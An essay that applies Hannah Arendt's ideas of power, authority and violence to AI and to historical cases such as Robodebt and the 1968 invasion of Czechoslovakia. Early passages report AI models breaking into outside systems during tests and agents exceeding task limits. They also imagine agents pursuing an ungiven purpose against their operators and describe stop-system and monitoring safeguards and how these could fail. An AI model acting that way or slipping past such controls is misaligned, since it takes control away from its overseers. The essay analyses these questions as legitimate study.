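Ten thousand agents under one instruction mainly lack the option of not taking part. Any household in a tenants' association can stop paying its dues, and if the spokeswoman resigns, the others elect a new one. The agents stay together because OpenAI gives them a task and pays for the computing, and they need no promises to one another. The difference is clearer in the German version of Arendt's definition of power, which requires people to act in agreement. The agents may well have used their messages to decide which approach to follow, but they did not decide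 whether to work on the problem at all.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Power in Arendt's sense belonged to the people at OpenAI who decided on the effort together and committed what Axios reports as "millions of dollars" to it.

This conclusion depends on how the agents behaved and could change. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in only went beyond the limits of a task. Agents that agreed among themselves on a purpose nobody had given them, and kept to it when their operators objected, would have most of what a human group has. Only the word "human" in Arendt's definition would then rule out calling this power.

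### A race that no one steers

Arendt thought teamwork in the sciences was enormously effective and perhaps America's outstanding contribution to modern science. She wrote that it had made trips to the moon less dangerous than weekend excursions, while the "greatest power on earth" could not end a war in one of the world's smallest countries. She suggested that power involves "we-will-and-we-can", and that science supplies only the "we-can". In her view, scientific progress follows its own "inexorable laws" and compels people to do whatever they can, regardless of consequences.

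Many people describe the development of AI in much the same way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI moved to slow down days after its closest rival, Anthropic, had argued that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Neither company was stopping, and both were preparing to list on the stock market. Managers at each firm can give reasons for what they do, but the pace of the whole business comes from each firm watching the other, just as the bank run comes from depositors watching the queue. It is reasonable to call this a force by Arendt's definition.

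In the first part of her book, Arendt ridicules the belief in progress, shared by liberals and Marxists, that the future is the necessary result of what people already know. She says predictions describe what will happen "if men do not act", and that the function of all action is to interrupt what would otherwise go on automatically. Her claim that the laws of science are inexorable fits with this only if it means they are inexorable for as long as nobody interferes, which is a much weaker claim.

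People do sometimes interfere. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, while Arendt was finishing her book, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them. The example is imperfect because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept making the weapons, but the United States did give up something it could do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test.

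One firm's pause does not slow its competitors. Similarly, Arendt wanted universities to give up war research but thought it naive to expect this to hinder the war effort. According to OpenAI's policy paper, setting a safe pace requires "collective action among frontier labs" together with government intervention. This implies that each firm is caught up in the race but that all of them together could change it. If they did, they would have what Arendt calls power.

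Calling the AI race a force also gives executives a convenient excuse. Arendt objected to white liberals who said "We are all guilty" of racism, because where all are guilty, no one is, and the confession helps the actual culprits hide. An executive who blames the race similarly hides his own responsibility for approving the budget, even if what he says about his rivals is true.

### Whether the many can still overpower a machine

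Arendt's strong individual has one body and has to sleep. A model can run as many copies without rest, and a copy on someone else's computers keeps running when the others stop. But every copy always needs electricity, chips and maintenance, and people control all of these.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use inside the company and release to the public. One safeguard is a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system goes down. Thirty-five seconds is quick for a company, but at the average pace of the Navier–Stokes effort, its agents would send about 300 more messages and produce over 14 million tokens in that time.

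The clock also starts only when someone gives the order, and several things must happen before then. Engineers must have connected every research job to the system, because it cannot stop a job it does not track. Monitoring must detect the trouble, which is not certain, since OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged, as The Next Web reports, that a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives. Then somebody must act on the warning. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) lists an alert that did not lead to the expected halt among the company's reasons for changing its procedures.

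After the halt, the researchers must not restart the job somewhere else, and managers have to back the person who stopped it, which can be difficult for them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders may approve or reject the safeguards that the safety group recommends before a model's release, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Leaders who can reject a safeguard can presumably also give in to a team that wants to restart its job.

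Some stops need nobody to act at the moment they happen. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop removes the hesitation but still depends on people. Some agreed on the rule beforehand, and others have to leave it switched on when it interrupts something they care about.

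So the many can still overpower the machine here, but "the many" are a few hundred employees at most, and they can stop only what runs on their own company's computers. Stopping an unwilling firm, or a copy running elsewhere, takes a larger group acting through law. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes American lawmakers pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill amid a wave of security incidents at AI companies. In one of these, a model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing contractor's mistake gave it internet access. The lawmakers were responding to models breaking into systems, though Arendt might have taken the bill as proof that groups turn against independence.

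### One model in four situations

Suppose one model proves a theorem, writes a firm's software, and guides a weapon, while a company racing its competitors trains the model's successor.

When an AI model proves a theorem, Arendt's term "strength" fits. The model is also an implement of the people who chose the problem and paid for the computing, but the achievement rests on what the model can do. The proof's validity also does not depend on anyone's support, since a valid proof stays valid even if every mathematician dislikes it.

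When the model writes the firm's software, "implement" is the more informative term, because the firm supplies the purpose and the model replaces the strength of the firm's programmers. Programmers who could stop the business by refusing to work had power as a group, partly because the firm needed what each of them could do. Once a tool supplies that, they can still walk out together, but the walkout may not stop the business.

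A model that guides a weapon may be using the same ability it uses for other tasks, but somebody is now using the model to hurt or destroy, so the act is violence and the model is an implement of violence. The people who set the target commit that violence. If the weapon struck something nobody had aimed at, none of Arendt's terms would fit well, because violence is a means to an end and nobody would have chosen the end.

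The race to train the successor is the only one of the four to which "force" applies. The new model itself will have strength, as the old one does. Each company can truthfully say that its rivals would keep going if it stopped. "Force" would no longer apply if the companies agreed to slow down and kept to the agreement.

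## Authority, automated administration and obedience to AI

In Arendt's sense, a father exercises authority only when his daughter puts on her coat simply because he tells her to. If she does it because he threatened her, he has coerced her, and if she does it because he convinced her that it is cold, she is acting on her own judgement. A father can therefore lose his authority either by beating his child or by arguing with her.

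Arendt (1961) had drawn the line more carefully in "What Is Authority?", an essay in *Between Past and Future*. She says there that authority has failed wherever someone uses force, but that arguments only leave it "in abeyance". This version is better because most parents explain some of their rules, and their children still do as they are told the next day. The effect of force is harder to undo, because a child whose father has hit her knows from then on that he may do it again if she refuses.

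Arendt calls contempt the greatest enemy of authority and laughter the surest way to undermine it. She doesn't say why, but a reason follows from her view that authority needs neither coercion nor persuasion. A teacher whose class laughs at him can punish the pupils or try to justify himself to them, but either way he has stopped relying on authority. Contempt doesn't undermine a tyrant in the same way, because he can keep ruling as long as people fear him.

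She had recent events at Berkeley in mind. The political theorists Sheldon Wolin and John Schaar had written that the university's administrators and teachers had lost the respect of many students, and that when authority leaves, power enters. Arendt agreed, but said that student power entered first, because the students outnumbered everyone else on campus. The university then turned to violence to break that power. She thought an institution that rests on respect has great difficulty dealing with power without violence.

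Personal authority belongs to a particular person, such as a parent or teacher, who can quickly lose it by acting foolishly. The authority of an office passes to each new holder and can survive much foolish behavior. Arendt's example is a priest, who can grant valid absolution even when he is drunk. His parishioners may despise him and still believe that God has forgiven them, as long as they do not despise the priesthood.

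An office does not need an admirable holder to have authority, so a machine can carry that authority too. Many drivers stop at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning, though the light comes with no explanation and no police officer is watching. Habit and fear of cameras account for some of this. The rest is recognition of the authority of traffic law, which the light carries much as the drunken priest carries the Church's. If the light stays red for ten minutes, drivers will start to go through it.

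### Rome, and whether authority has vanished

The Roman senate was Arendt's model of an office with authority. The Romans held the founding of their city sacred and thought it bound every later generation. Power lay with the people, while the senators had authority as heirs of the founders. Arendt derives the Latin word for authority, *auctoritas*, from *augere*, to augment, because the senators added the weight of the founding to what the people decided. She quotes the historian Theodor Mommsen, who described the senate's word as "more than advice and less than a command". Nobody could safely ignore it, though the senators didn't use coercion to make people listen.

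The Catholic Church later took over the arrangement, claiming the senate's authority for itself and leaving power to the princes. In Arendt's account, authority, religion and tradition supported one another from then on, until the modern age undermined religion and tradition, and finally authority. She says she should perhaps have asked what authority was rather than what it is, since it "has vanished from the modern world". For her, the clearest symptom was that even parents and teachers could no longer take their authority for granted.

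Her own writings show that "vanished" is too strong. Arendt (1956), in *Authority in the Twentieth Century*, acknowledged that the Catholic Church had survived as an authoritarian institution, and in 1970 she called the university the only secular institution still based on authority. In the 1961 essay she compares the senate to the judiciary, which has hardly any power of its own but is the highest authority in constitutional governments. But she said she meant one specific form of authority, valid in the West for many centuries, and not authority in general. That narrower claim is plausible, since few people now obey anyone because of a sacred founding.

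On 4 January 1969, the *New York Times* reported that New York subway passengers had refused to leave a defective train. They were defying what Arendt calls the "derivative, purely functional form" of authority. The transit staff's authority came from their job rather than from a political founding. Passengers usually get off a defective train when the staff ask them to, because they assume the staff know when a train has to be emptied.

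One news story is weak evidence that authority in general had broken down. The passengers may have thought that staying on a train with faulty doors would get them home sooner than waiting on the platform. But this is partly Arendt's point, because functional authority works only while people obey without making that calculation.

### Following a machine's advice

AI systems mostly give advice, and the Roman example shows that advice can have authority. A chatbot also cannot punish a user who ignores it. The remaining question is whether people follow its advice without being given reasons and, if so, whether they do so because they recognise its authority or because of something else.

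A driver who turns left on her satnav's instruction may have any of several motives. She may have looked at the traffic on the screen and agreed, in which case she was persuaded. She may trust the satnav because it has got her home before, or she may not want to work out a route herself. She recognises its authority only if she thinks it is entitled to decide. One test is whether she feels she has disobeyed when she ignores it. A driver who ignores a volunteer in a yellow vest waving cars into a field knows that she has disobeyed someone, but hardly anybody feels that way about a satnav.

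Many people follow AI advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Most participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. The researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Among people with the most serious problems, the figure was still 62 per cent.

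These figures are self-reported, and the high figure for hobbies suggests that some people were doing what they already partly wanted to do. The model could also explain its advice, so the trial cannot separate persuasion from authority. One result points away from authority, since an order doesn't need to suit the person who obeys it. People followed the advice more often when the model had their personal details (77.7 per cent against 73.6), presumably because the advice suited them better.

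Other researchers have directly varied whether advice comes with reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people a moral dilemma about whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, and half also read the argument for that advice. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that the same advice came from a human moral advisor.

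When ChatGPT advised pushing and gave an argument, 70 per cent of participants thought it right to push, against 27 per cent when it advised the opposite. Without the arguments, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. So people followed advice that came with neither reasons nor sanctions, which looks like authority by Arendt's definition. But on a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.28 and the human advisor's at 2.91, and the two had about the same influence. Krügel and colleagues concluded that people find a dilemma a burden and will take any easy way out of it. If they are right, the participants wanted relief from the decision, and tossing a coin might have given some of them nearly as much.

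Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, presented people with everyday choices between self-interest and generosity. In one, your uncle has agreed to buy your old laptop for $200, and you then find you could get $300 for it online. An AI adviser recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and resent a low price. A recommendation without reasons moved participants about seven points towards the selfish option on a hundred-point scale, and good reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons moved them about seven points away from it.

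People who recognised the adviser's authority would not have needed to look at its reasons. These participants looked at them, if only briefly, and were less willing to follow the advice when the reasons were ridiculous. Landes and colleagues describe this as deferring to advice that seems good enough.

Another experiment tested whether the adviser's record mattered. Some participants first asked an AI system two questions and received silly answers, for instance that daily interpretive dance would improve harmony at work. They rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while people who had received sensible answers rated theirs at 38. Both groups then read the same sensible advice on a dilemma, and it influenced them equally. Trust in a track record therefore doesn't explain why participants followed the advice. Authority doesn't either, because the silly answers gave people good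 reason for contempt, which should have destroyed it.

When money is at stake, people seem to treat AI advice as one opinion among others rather than obey it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio recommended by an AI model, half the time with a short rationale. Afterwards, 81 per cent changed their allocation. Nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about half way, and the rationale made no detectable difference.

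Explanations can matter where there is a right answer, though not always by helping people think. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right three times out of four. Explanations did not help them spot wrong advice, but made their judgements somewhat more accurate because they followed the system more often and it was mostly right. Some participants could also see what the system had concluded from the photographs and from the car's specifications separately. They followed it more when the two conclusions agreed, although the study was designed so that agreement did not make the system more likely to be right.

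The behaviour closest to unquestioning compliance is what Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted the AI's correct answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, so most of them probably weren't checking.

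For Arendt, the hallmark of authority is unquestioning *recognition*, and people who copy an answer to be done with a question have not recognised anyone's standing. If they would start checking answers once they were paid for each mistake they found, convenience would explain their copying better than authority does.

People may still see some authority in AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) found that religious people were more open to asking AI for moral advice. How much authority they thought AI had as a moral adviser explained part of this link, and a general habit of seeking moral guidance from many sources explained more of it. Someone who consults many sources does not treat any one of them as final.

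On this evidence, AI advice has much influence but little authority. Several of the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and people who have since read about AI solving famous mathematical problems may defer more readily. If so, they would probably be trusting its track record. An AI system would gain authority more easily as the red light does, by working on behalf of an office that people already recognise.

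### Lazar's "automatic authorities"

The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the word "authority" differently. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) applies the title phrase to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know and have and what their options will be. By power he means one party's control over another, the sense that Arendt left out. His examples include search engines, the ranking of posts on social media, and a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

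By Arendt's definition, most of these have no authority. A person who reads search results in the order they appear hasn't recognised anyone's claim to be obeyed, and may not know that anybody chose the order. Lazar's term is useful because it covers influence that people don't notice and so cannot recognise or refuse.

Lazar has a separate standard of "proper authority", which requires that the right people make the decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed their contact-tracing protocol so that health services could not combine it with manual contact tracing. The companies weighed privacy against public health on everyone's behalf. Lazar thinks the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies got the balance right.

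Authority in Lazar's sense is a right to decide, and an official can have it even if nobody listens. In Arendt's sense it exists only where people recognise it, so a skilful impostor can have it for a while. Lazar's sense is better for judging whether an arrangement is acceptable, and Arendt's for explaining why people go along with it.

### Rule by Nobody

Arendt considers bureaucracy, which she calls "rule by Nobody", a form of tyranny. Traditional theory defined tyranny as government that does not give account of itself. By that standard, she argues, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical kind of all, because there is no one left to even ask to answer for what is being done. In a fully developed bureaucracy, citizens have nobody to argue with, nobody to bring a grievance to, and nobody on whom their collective pressure could have any effect. Arendt thought that being unable to find the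 responsible person was among the most potent causes of the unrest of the 1960s.

Rule by Nobody can look like the authority of an office, because in both cases people comply without being given reasons. But Arendt says in her 1956 essay that even the harshest authoritarian government is bound by laws its leaders did not make, and that others can test its acts against those laws. In a bureaucratic tyranny, "administration and anonymous decision" replace due process of law. So an automated decision can have an office's authority if the office acts within the law and somebody answers for the result.

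Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, failed on both counts. The government wanted to recover welfare benefits it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only a yearly total, so a computer divided the total by 26. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, the calculation would show her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. She would therefore appear to have hidden income. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. Under Robodebt the welfare department asked the recipient to explain them, and if she could not find payslips that might be years old, it sent her a debt notice.

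In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement of a class action over the scheme. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the victims' lawyers reopened the case because of evidence from a royal commission, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The two compensation payments average about A$1,350 for each person it had pursued.

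At first the letters had the authority of the office that sent them. People who get a government letter naming an exact sum are likely to assume somebody has checked it, and some probably paid for this reason alone. Others paid because the government could take the money out of their tax refunds or send debt collectors, which is coercion. We can't tell from the totals how many people paid for each reason.

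A person who disputed the debt was in the situation Arendt describes. No official had looked at her case before the letter went out, so none could tell her why she owed the money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, found in 2017 that the first letters did not include the scheme's helpline number.

Yet the royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, identified people behind the "Nobody". Its July 2023 report found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She put her recommendations for legal action against individuals in a sealed chapter.

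Arendt's phrase therefore describes the position of the person who got the letter better than it describes the government. People had designed the scheme, approved it and ignored warnings about it, and they could be identified. But identifying them took a court case, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that one woman's debt was unlawful, and then a commission that could compel officials to testify. Most people disputing a bill for a few thousand dollars can neither bring a court case nor compel officials to testify. An automated system makes it even harder to find out who is responsible, because everyone involved can easily blame the computer.

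Robodebt calculated debts by division and did not need AI. Lazar says that it matters little whether a system counts as AI, since much older software raises most of the same problems. A language model would differ in one respect, though, because it could discuss a disputed debt with a claimant at any hour, for as long as she liked, and give reasons for every figure. She could then argue with it, and might be able to present her grievance if the model could pass it on to an official or correct the sum itself. But protest would have no effect on the model, because it does not stand for election and nobody can dismiss it in disgrace. If no official answered for its decisions, she would still be living under rule by Nobody, and the polite conversation might make this harder to notice.

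### Counsel from "the artificial brain"

Towards the end of *On Violence*, Arendt turns from the people a bureaucracy rules to the people at the top who take its advice. She cites the Czech writer Pavel Kohout and the Russian physicist Andrei Sakharov in a note, and quotes Sakharov's warning about an elite that draws its power from the counsels of "intellectual aides". He warns that this advice might be insidious, and might be directed at abstract problems "transformed in an unforeseen manner in the artificial brain" instead of human objectives. Arendt adds a jab at aides who believe that computers can think.

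Sakharov worried about advice whose purpose has changed without anyone intending it, and which still looks good to the people who act on it. Robodebt was a different case, because the computer did exactly the sum that officials had chosen, and lawyers had told them what was wrong with it. The experiments on moral advice make Sakharov's worry reasonable. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study caught the sentient laptops, but they accepted a bare recommendation as readily as a well-argued one. People who check only for obvious nonsense will reject ridiculous advice, but they have no protection against advice that is plausible and wrong. A minister with many decisions to make may check no more carefully than the participants did.

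## Violence: how it destroys power and why Arendt says it cannot create it

Arendt calls violence instrumental in two senses, as the Hannah Arendt Center (2014) points out. People need instruments to commit violence, and violence cannot supply its own end, so it makes sense only in light of something else the violent person wants. A robber, for example, uses a gun to get money.

A gun lets a robber empty a full bank without anyone's support. But Arendt goes too far when she says that violence always needs implements. In one of her own examples, Herman Melville's sailor Billy Budd kills his false accuser with a single punch. Her argument about power concerns crowds, though, and anyone who wants to subdue a crowd does need a weapon, because a fist reaches only one person at a time.

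Her point about ends comes from *The Human Condition*, where, as Bernstein explains, she finds an element of violence in all making. A carpenter kills a tree to get wood, and the finished table justifies the felling. Without this kind of violence, people would have no lasting world to live in. The problem arises when rulers think of a state as something to be made, because they then treat citizens as the material. Presbey (1992), in *Hannah Arendt on Power, Consent, and Coercion*, concludes that treating people as raw material for a plan is always an act of violence. That is broader than Arendt's later definition of violence, since a town planner can ignore the residents without hurting anyone.

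Unlike wood, people also respond in ways nobody can foresee, so a general doesn't know what a war will leave behind the way a carpenter knows what a table will look like. Arendt infers that the means people use in politics usually matter more to the future than their goals do.

### Legitimacy and justification

If the landlord asks the tenants' spokeswoman by what right she speaks for the building, she can answer that the tenants founded an association and elected her. If she knocks a man down in the stairwell, her election doesn't justify it. She has to say what she was trying to prevent, for instance that he was about to hit somebody. In Arendt's terms, the association's power is legitimate because of how people originally came together, while the blow may be justified by an end still in the future. Arendt concludes that violence can be justifiable, but it "never will be legitimate".

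Violence becomes harder to justify as its goal gets more distant. Nobody objects to violence in self-defence, because the danger is present and obvious. When someone kills to bring about a just society in thirty years, the death is certain but no one can predict the result.

Most people would call it legitimate violence when a police officer shoots a hostage-taker, which seems to contradict Arendt's claim that violence can be justifiable but never legitimate. Arendt can reply that the officer's position is legitimate and the shot justifiable. Her position gives her a right to intervene that a passer-by may lack, but investigators will still ask what the shot was for, and she cannot answer that parliament founded the police force long ago. On this point, Arendt's disagreement with Weber, who wrote of legitimate violence, is mostly about words.

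Arendt, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the critic Susan Sontag spoke at the 1967 panel discussion that led to Arendt's book. In the transcript, *The Legitimacy of Violence as a Political Act?*, Chomsky uses "legitimacy" and "justification" almost the other way round from Arendt. He says legitimacy takes account of an action's consequences, so violence is illegitimate unless it removes a greater evil. By the end of the evening he was calling the same thing a justification.

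Arendt and Chomsky disagreed about more than vocabulary when they discussed South Vietnam, where the Communist-led National Liberation Front was killing village officials. Both rejected this terror. Chomsky insisted on comparing the consequences of using and not using it, and said he would have accepted it if the peasants could not otherwise have escaped permanent bondage. He did not think terror had achieved this, because he attributed the Front's success to its organisation and programme. Arendt said that "we cannot possibly agree with it", and makes no such comparison in the published transcript. Her book gives a better reason, that the promised society was too far off to justify the killings. But that reason requires asking about ends and consequences, as Chomsky did.

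Arendt also argues that violence cannot be the essence of government because it needs something else to justify it, and whatever needs such justification "cannot be the essence of anything". She considers power, like peace, an end in itself. Her argument fails, because cutting is the essence of a knife and people still need a reason to cut. Her observation that governments depend on support is a much better argument for the same conclusion.

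### How violence destroys power

Arendt remarks that a gun gets the most instant and perfect obedience, but she doesn't explain in detail how violence destroys power. Readers can infer the steps from her definitions.

Suppose the landlord, tired of the rent strike, hires six men with clubs. They could not fight forty households at once, so they go from door to door. Each tenant faces them alone, and paying makes sense for anyone who doubts that the neighbours will hold out. Every payment gives the remaining strikers more reason for doubt. After a week the tenants may hate the landlord more than ever, but nobody comes to the meetings. They have lost the ability to act together, even if the men never hit anyone. In a passage from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that The Marginalian (2016) quotes, Arendt says that isolated people "are powerless by definition".

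The landlord now gets his rent, but only as long as the men keep calling. Presbey puts the ways of getting people to cooperate on a scale from free consent through manipulation, lies and threats to physical constraint. A tenant who gives in to threats still brings the landlord the money himself, but one who refuses even then has to be dragged out of his flat, which takes more men and more time. Presbey takes from Arendt the idea that prisons and occupied territories therefore cost too much to keep up for very long.

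The landlord has become weaker in another way. He used to rely on the courts, on the neighbours' good opinion and on his tenants' habit of paying. Now he relies on six men, who can demand more money.

Arendt's main example is Czechoslovakia in August 1968, when Soviet-led troops invaded to stop the reforms of the Communist leader Alexander Dubček. She calls the clash between tanks and unarmed citizens a textbook case of violence meeting power in their pure states. People took down street signs to confuse the soldiers and climbed up to argue with tank crews. The invaders' plan to install a government of collaborators failed within days, and Dubček stayed in office until April 1969. His successor, Gustáv Husák, then purged several hundred thousand people from the party, many of whom also lost their jobs.

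The Soviet government needed local officials as well as tanks to restore control. Arendt says that an occupier looks at once for "a native power base", and the Soviet government found one in Husák's part of the Czechoslovak party, whose officials could deal with dissenters one at a time. The country complied for twenty years, and the regime collapsed within weeks in 1989, when it could no longer count on Soviet troops to rescue it. This fits the claim that compliance lasts only while the threat does, although a threat that lasts twenty years gives rulers most of what they want.

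Arendt also took the invasion as a sign that the Soviet government's power was shrinking. That is plausible, because Moscow could no longer count on the Czechoslovak party. But the invasion alone does not prove it, since a ruler might send tanks out of habit or contempt rather than weakness.

Arendt has little doubt that violence wins a head-on clash with power. She thinks Gandhi's nonviolent campaign succeeded because he faced England, and that against Stalin's Russia, Hitler's Germany or even pre-war Japan it would have ended in "massacre and submission". Gandhi's method disrupts the first step by which violence destroys power, in which threatened people comply. If the tenants still refuse to pay when faced with the clubs, the landlord must give in or carry out his threat forty times. Presbey describes nonviolent resisters as putting the same choice to their rulers, who must meet their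 demands or lock them all up. Stalin locked up millions, far more than the tens of thousands of Gandhi's followers the British jailed.

Arendt says only that England in India and France in Algeria had "good reasons for their restraint". Her theory suggests that one reason was the need to keep the support of voters at home. But "restraint" is accurate only if it means stopping short of extermination. British-led troops killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar in 1919, and in Algeria the French army tortured prisoners in a war that killed hundreds of thousands.

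Violence can also weaken the victor's own power. Opponents of the British Empire feared that officials who learned to rule by violence abroad would govern the same way at home, making the English the last "subject race". Arendt saw this happening at Berkeley in 1969, when National Guardsmen used a gas on students that the army was using in Vietnam and stopped people from leaving the area. Her example is weak, because American police had been using tear gas for decades.

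France in 1958 is a better example. The government in Paris had come to depend on the army to hold Algeria, and that May the generals and settlers in Algiers revolted against it. The Fourth Republic collapsed within weeks. The British, however, gave up most of their empire without losing constitutional government, so this does not always happen to a colonial power.

Champlin (2011) notes in *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* that governments run a similar risk when they answer violent protest at home, because their response can lose them the support they depend on. Arendt thought television viewers had watched authorities substitute violence for lost power during the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago. But polls found that more Americans sided with the Chicago police than with the demonstrators, and a government loses power this way only if the people watching object.

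### Terror

Arendt uses "terror" to mean a form of government, not attacks by small groups. It begins when violence has destroyed all power and stays in control. A tyrant may leave people alone if they keep quiet, but under terror even they are not safe. The police rely on people being cut off from one another, which social scientists call atomization, and use informers, who might be anyone, to keep them that way. According to Bernstein, Arendt had argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that such a regime picks its victims without regard to what they have done or thought. People therefore can no longer rely even on fear to guide their behavior.

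Loyalty gives no more protection than innocence does. Arendt thinks a terrorist regime fears all power, even that of its friends, and so ends by attacking its own supporters, when "yesterday's executioner becomes today's victim." Stalin's secret police chiefs Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov fit this description. Yagoda organised the first of the great Moscow show trials, and Stalin had him shot in 1938. Yezhov replaced him and directed the worst of the killing, and Stalin had him shot in 1940.

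Arendt says that power disappears entirely at this point. That can't be quite right, because people still carried out Yezhov's arrest, and she had said a few pages earlier that even a totalitarian ruler needs a power basis in his secret police. A safer claim is that terror uses up the power it depends on, so the ruler has to limit it or his state will stop working. Stalin cut back the mass arrests at the end of 1938.

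Arendt explains the relaxation of terror after Stalin's death in a similar way. She thinks his officials realised that more terror would lead to paralysis rather than an uprising, against which terror is the best safeguard. She cites no evidence about what they thought, and they may simply have wanted to stay alive. But the two motives are connected, because an official who expects to be arrested whatever he decides will try to decide nothing, and a country full of such officials cannot function.

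### Why violence cannot create power

Arendt writes, "Violence can destroy power; it is utterly incapable of creating it." Her reasons for the second claim are spread over the chapter, and together they make the following argument.

1. Power is a group's ability to act together, and it lasts only while the members support what they are doing.
2. Violence gets people to comply by hurting them or threatening to.
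3. Someone who complies only because of a threat does not support what he is doing, and stops when the threat ends.
4. Violence by itself therefore produces compliance and not support.
5. Violence by itself therefore does not produce power.

Arendt's sentence leaves out the words "by itself", and it has at least three possible meanings.

On the conceptual reading, Arendt's claim that violence cannot create power means that obedience under threat is not power. This follows from her premises, much as it follows from the meaning of "consent" that a signature at gunpoint is not consent. Read this way, the claim is a useful reply to Mao because it shows that the man with the gun has something different from what a popular movement has, but no event could contradict it.

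Presbey objects that people who blindly obey a leader can also act in concert, and that Arendt could call such a group dangerous but could not call it powerless. When Malcolm X regarded himself as merely the servant of Elijah Muhammad, his devotion made the Nation of Islam stronger. The objection is correct, but it does not undermine the conceptual reading, because Malcolm X followed his leader out of belief and not under threat.

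On the constitutive reading, violence may have to come before power can form, but it is not part of what power consists of. Bernstein, in *Violence*, attributes a view like this to Arendt's account of the American Revolution, in which the war of liberation came before the true revolution. The colonists may have needed a war to end British rule, but only their debates, promises and compromises could produce a constitution.

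Oranlı (2021), in *Fanon's Frame of Violence*, instead reads *On Revolution* as saying that every political beginning presupposes violence. The book does retell the founding murders of Abel by Cain and Remus by Romulus. But Bernstein reads the book as refuting the tradition behind those stories, and he is probably right, since Arendt later uses the American founding as evidence against the belief that all foundations need violence.

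The premises support the constitutive reading better as an account of how power starts than of how large groups keep it. Many people pay taxes willingly because they know the state will make cheats pay too. If the state stopped doing so, honest taxpayers would feel like fools and some would stop paying, so the threat against cheats helps keep the willing members together. Arendt can reply that the tax office needs support before it can threaten anyone, which is true but shows only that support comes first.

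On the causal reading, violence never creates power. Arendt's phrase "utterly incapable" suggests this reading, which would matter most to someone planning an uprising. The five premises don't support it, because they concern only what violence does by itself to the people it threatens. Violence also affects people who watch it or are angry about what it has done to others. In 1967, Chomsky said that recruitment to the Viet Cong had at least tripled in the first year of the massive American bombing of South Vietnam. If so, the bombing helped create power for the Viet Cong.

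Arendt's claim that power and violence are opposites doesn't show that violence can never lead to power. War and peace are opposites too, and she says herself that a war can end in peace. She would also need the premise that nothing violence sets off ever leads people to act together, and only the record of wars and uprisings could support that.

### Fanon's objection

Arendt's premises are about people held at gunpoint, while Frantz Fanon wrote about people who take up guns together. Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, worked in Algeria and joined its National Liberation Front in the war against France. In *The Wretched of the Earth*, he argued that settlers ruled by violence and that the colonised absorbed the settlers' contempt until they felt inferior and could not act. He thought that by fighting back, they lost their fear, discovered that others were just as angry, and began to act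 as one people. He believed they could turn the same energy against poverty and illiteracy after independence.

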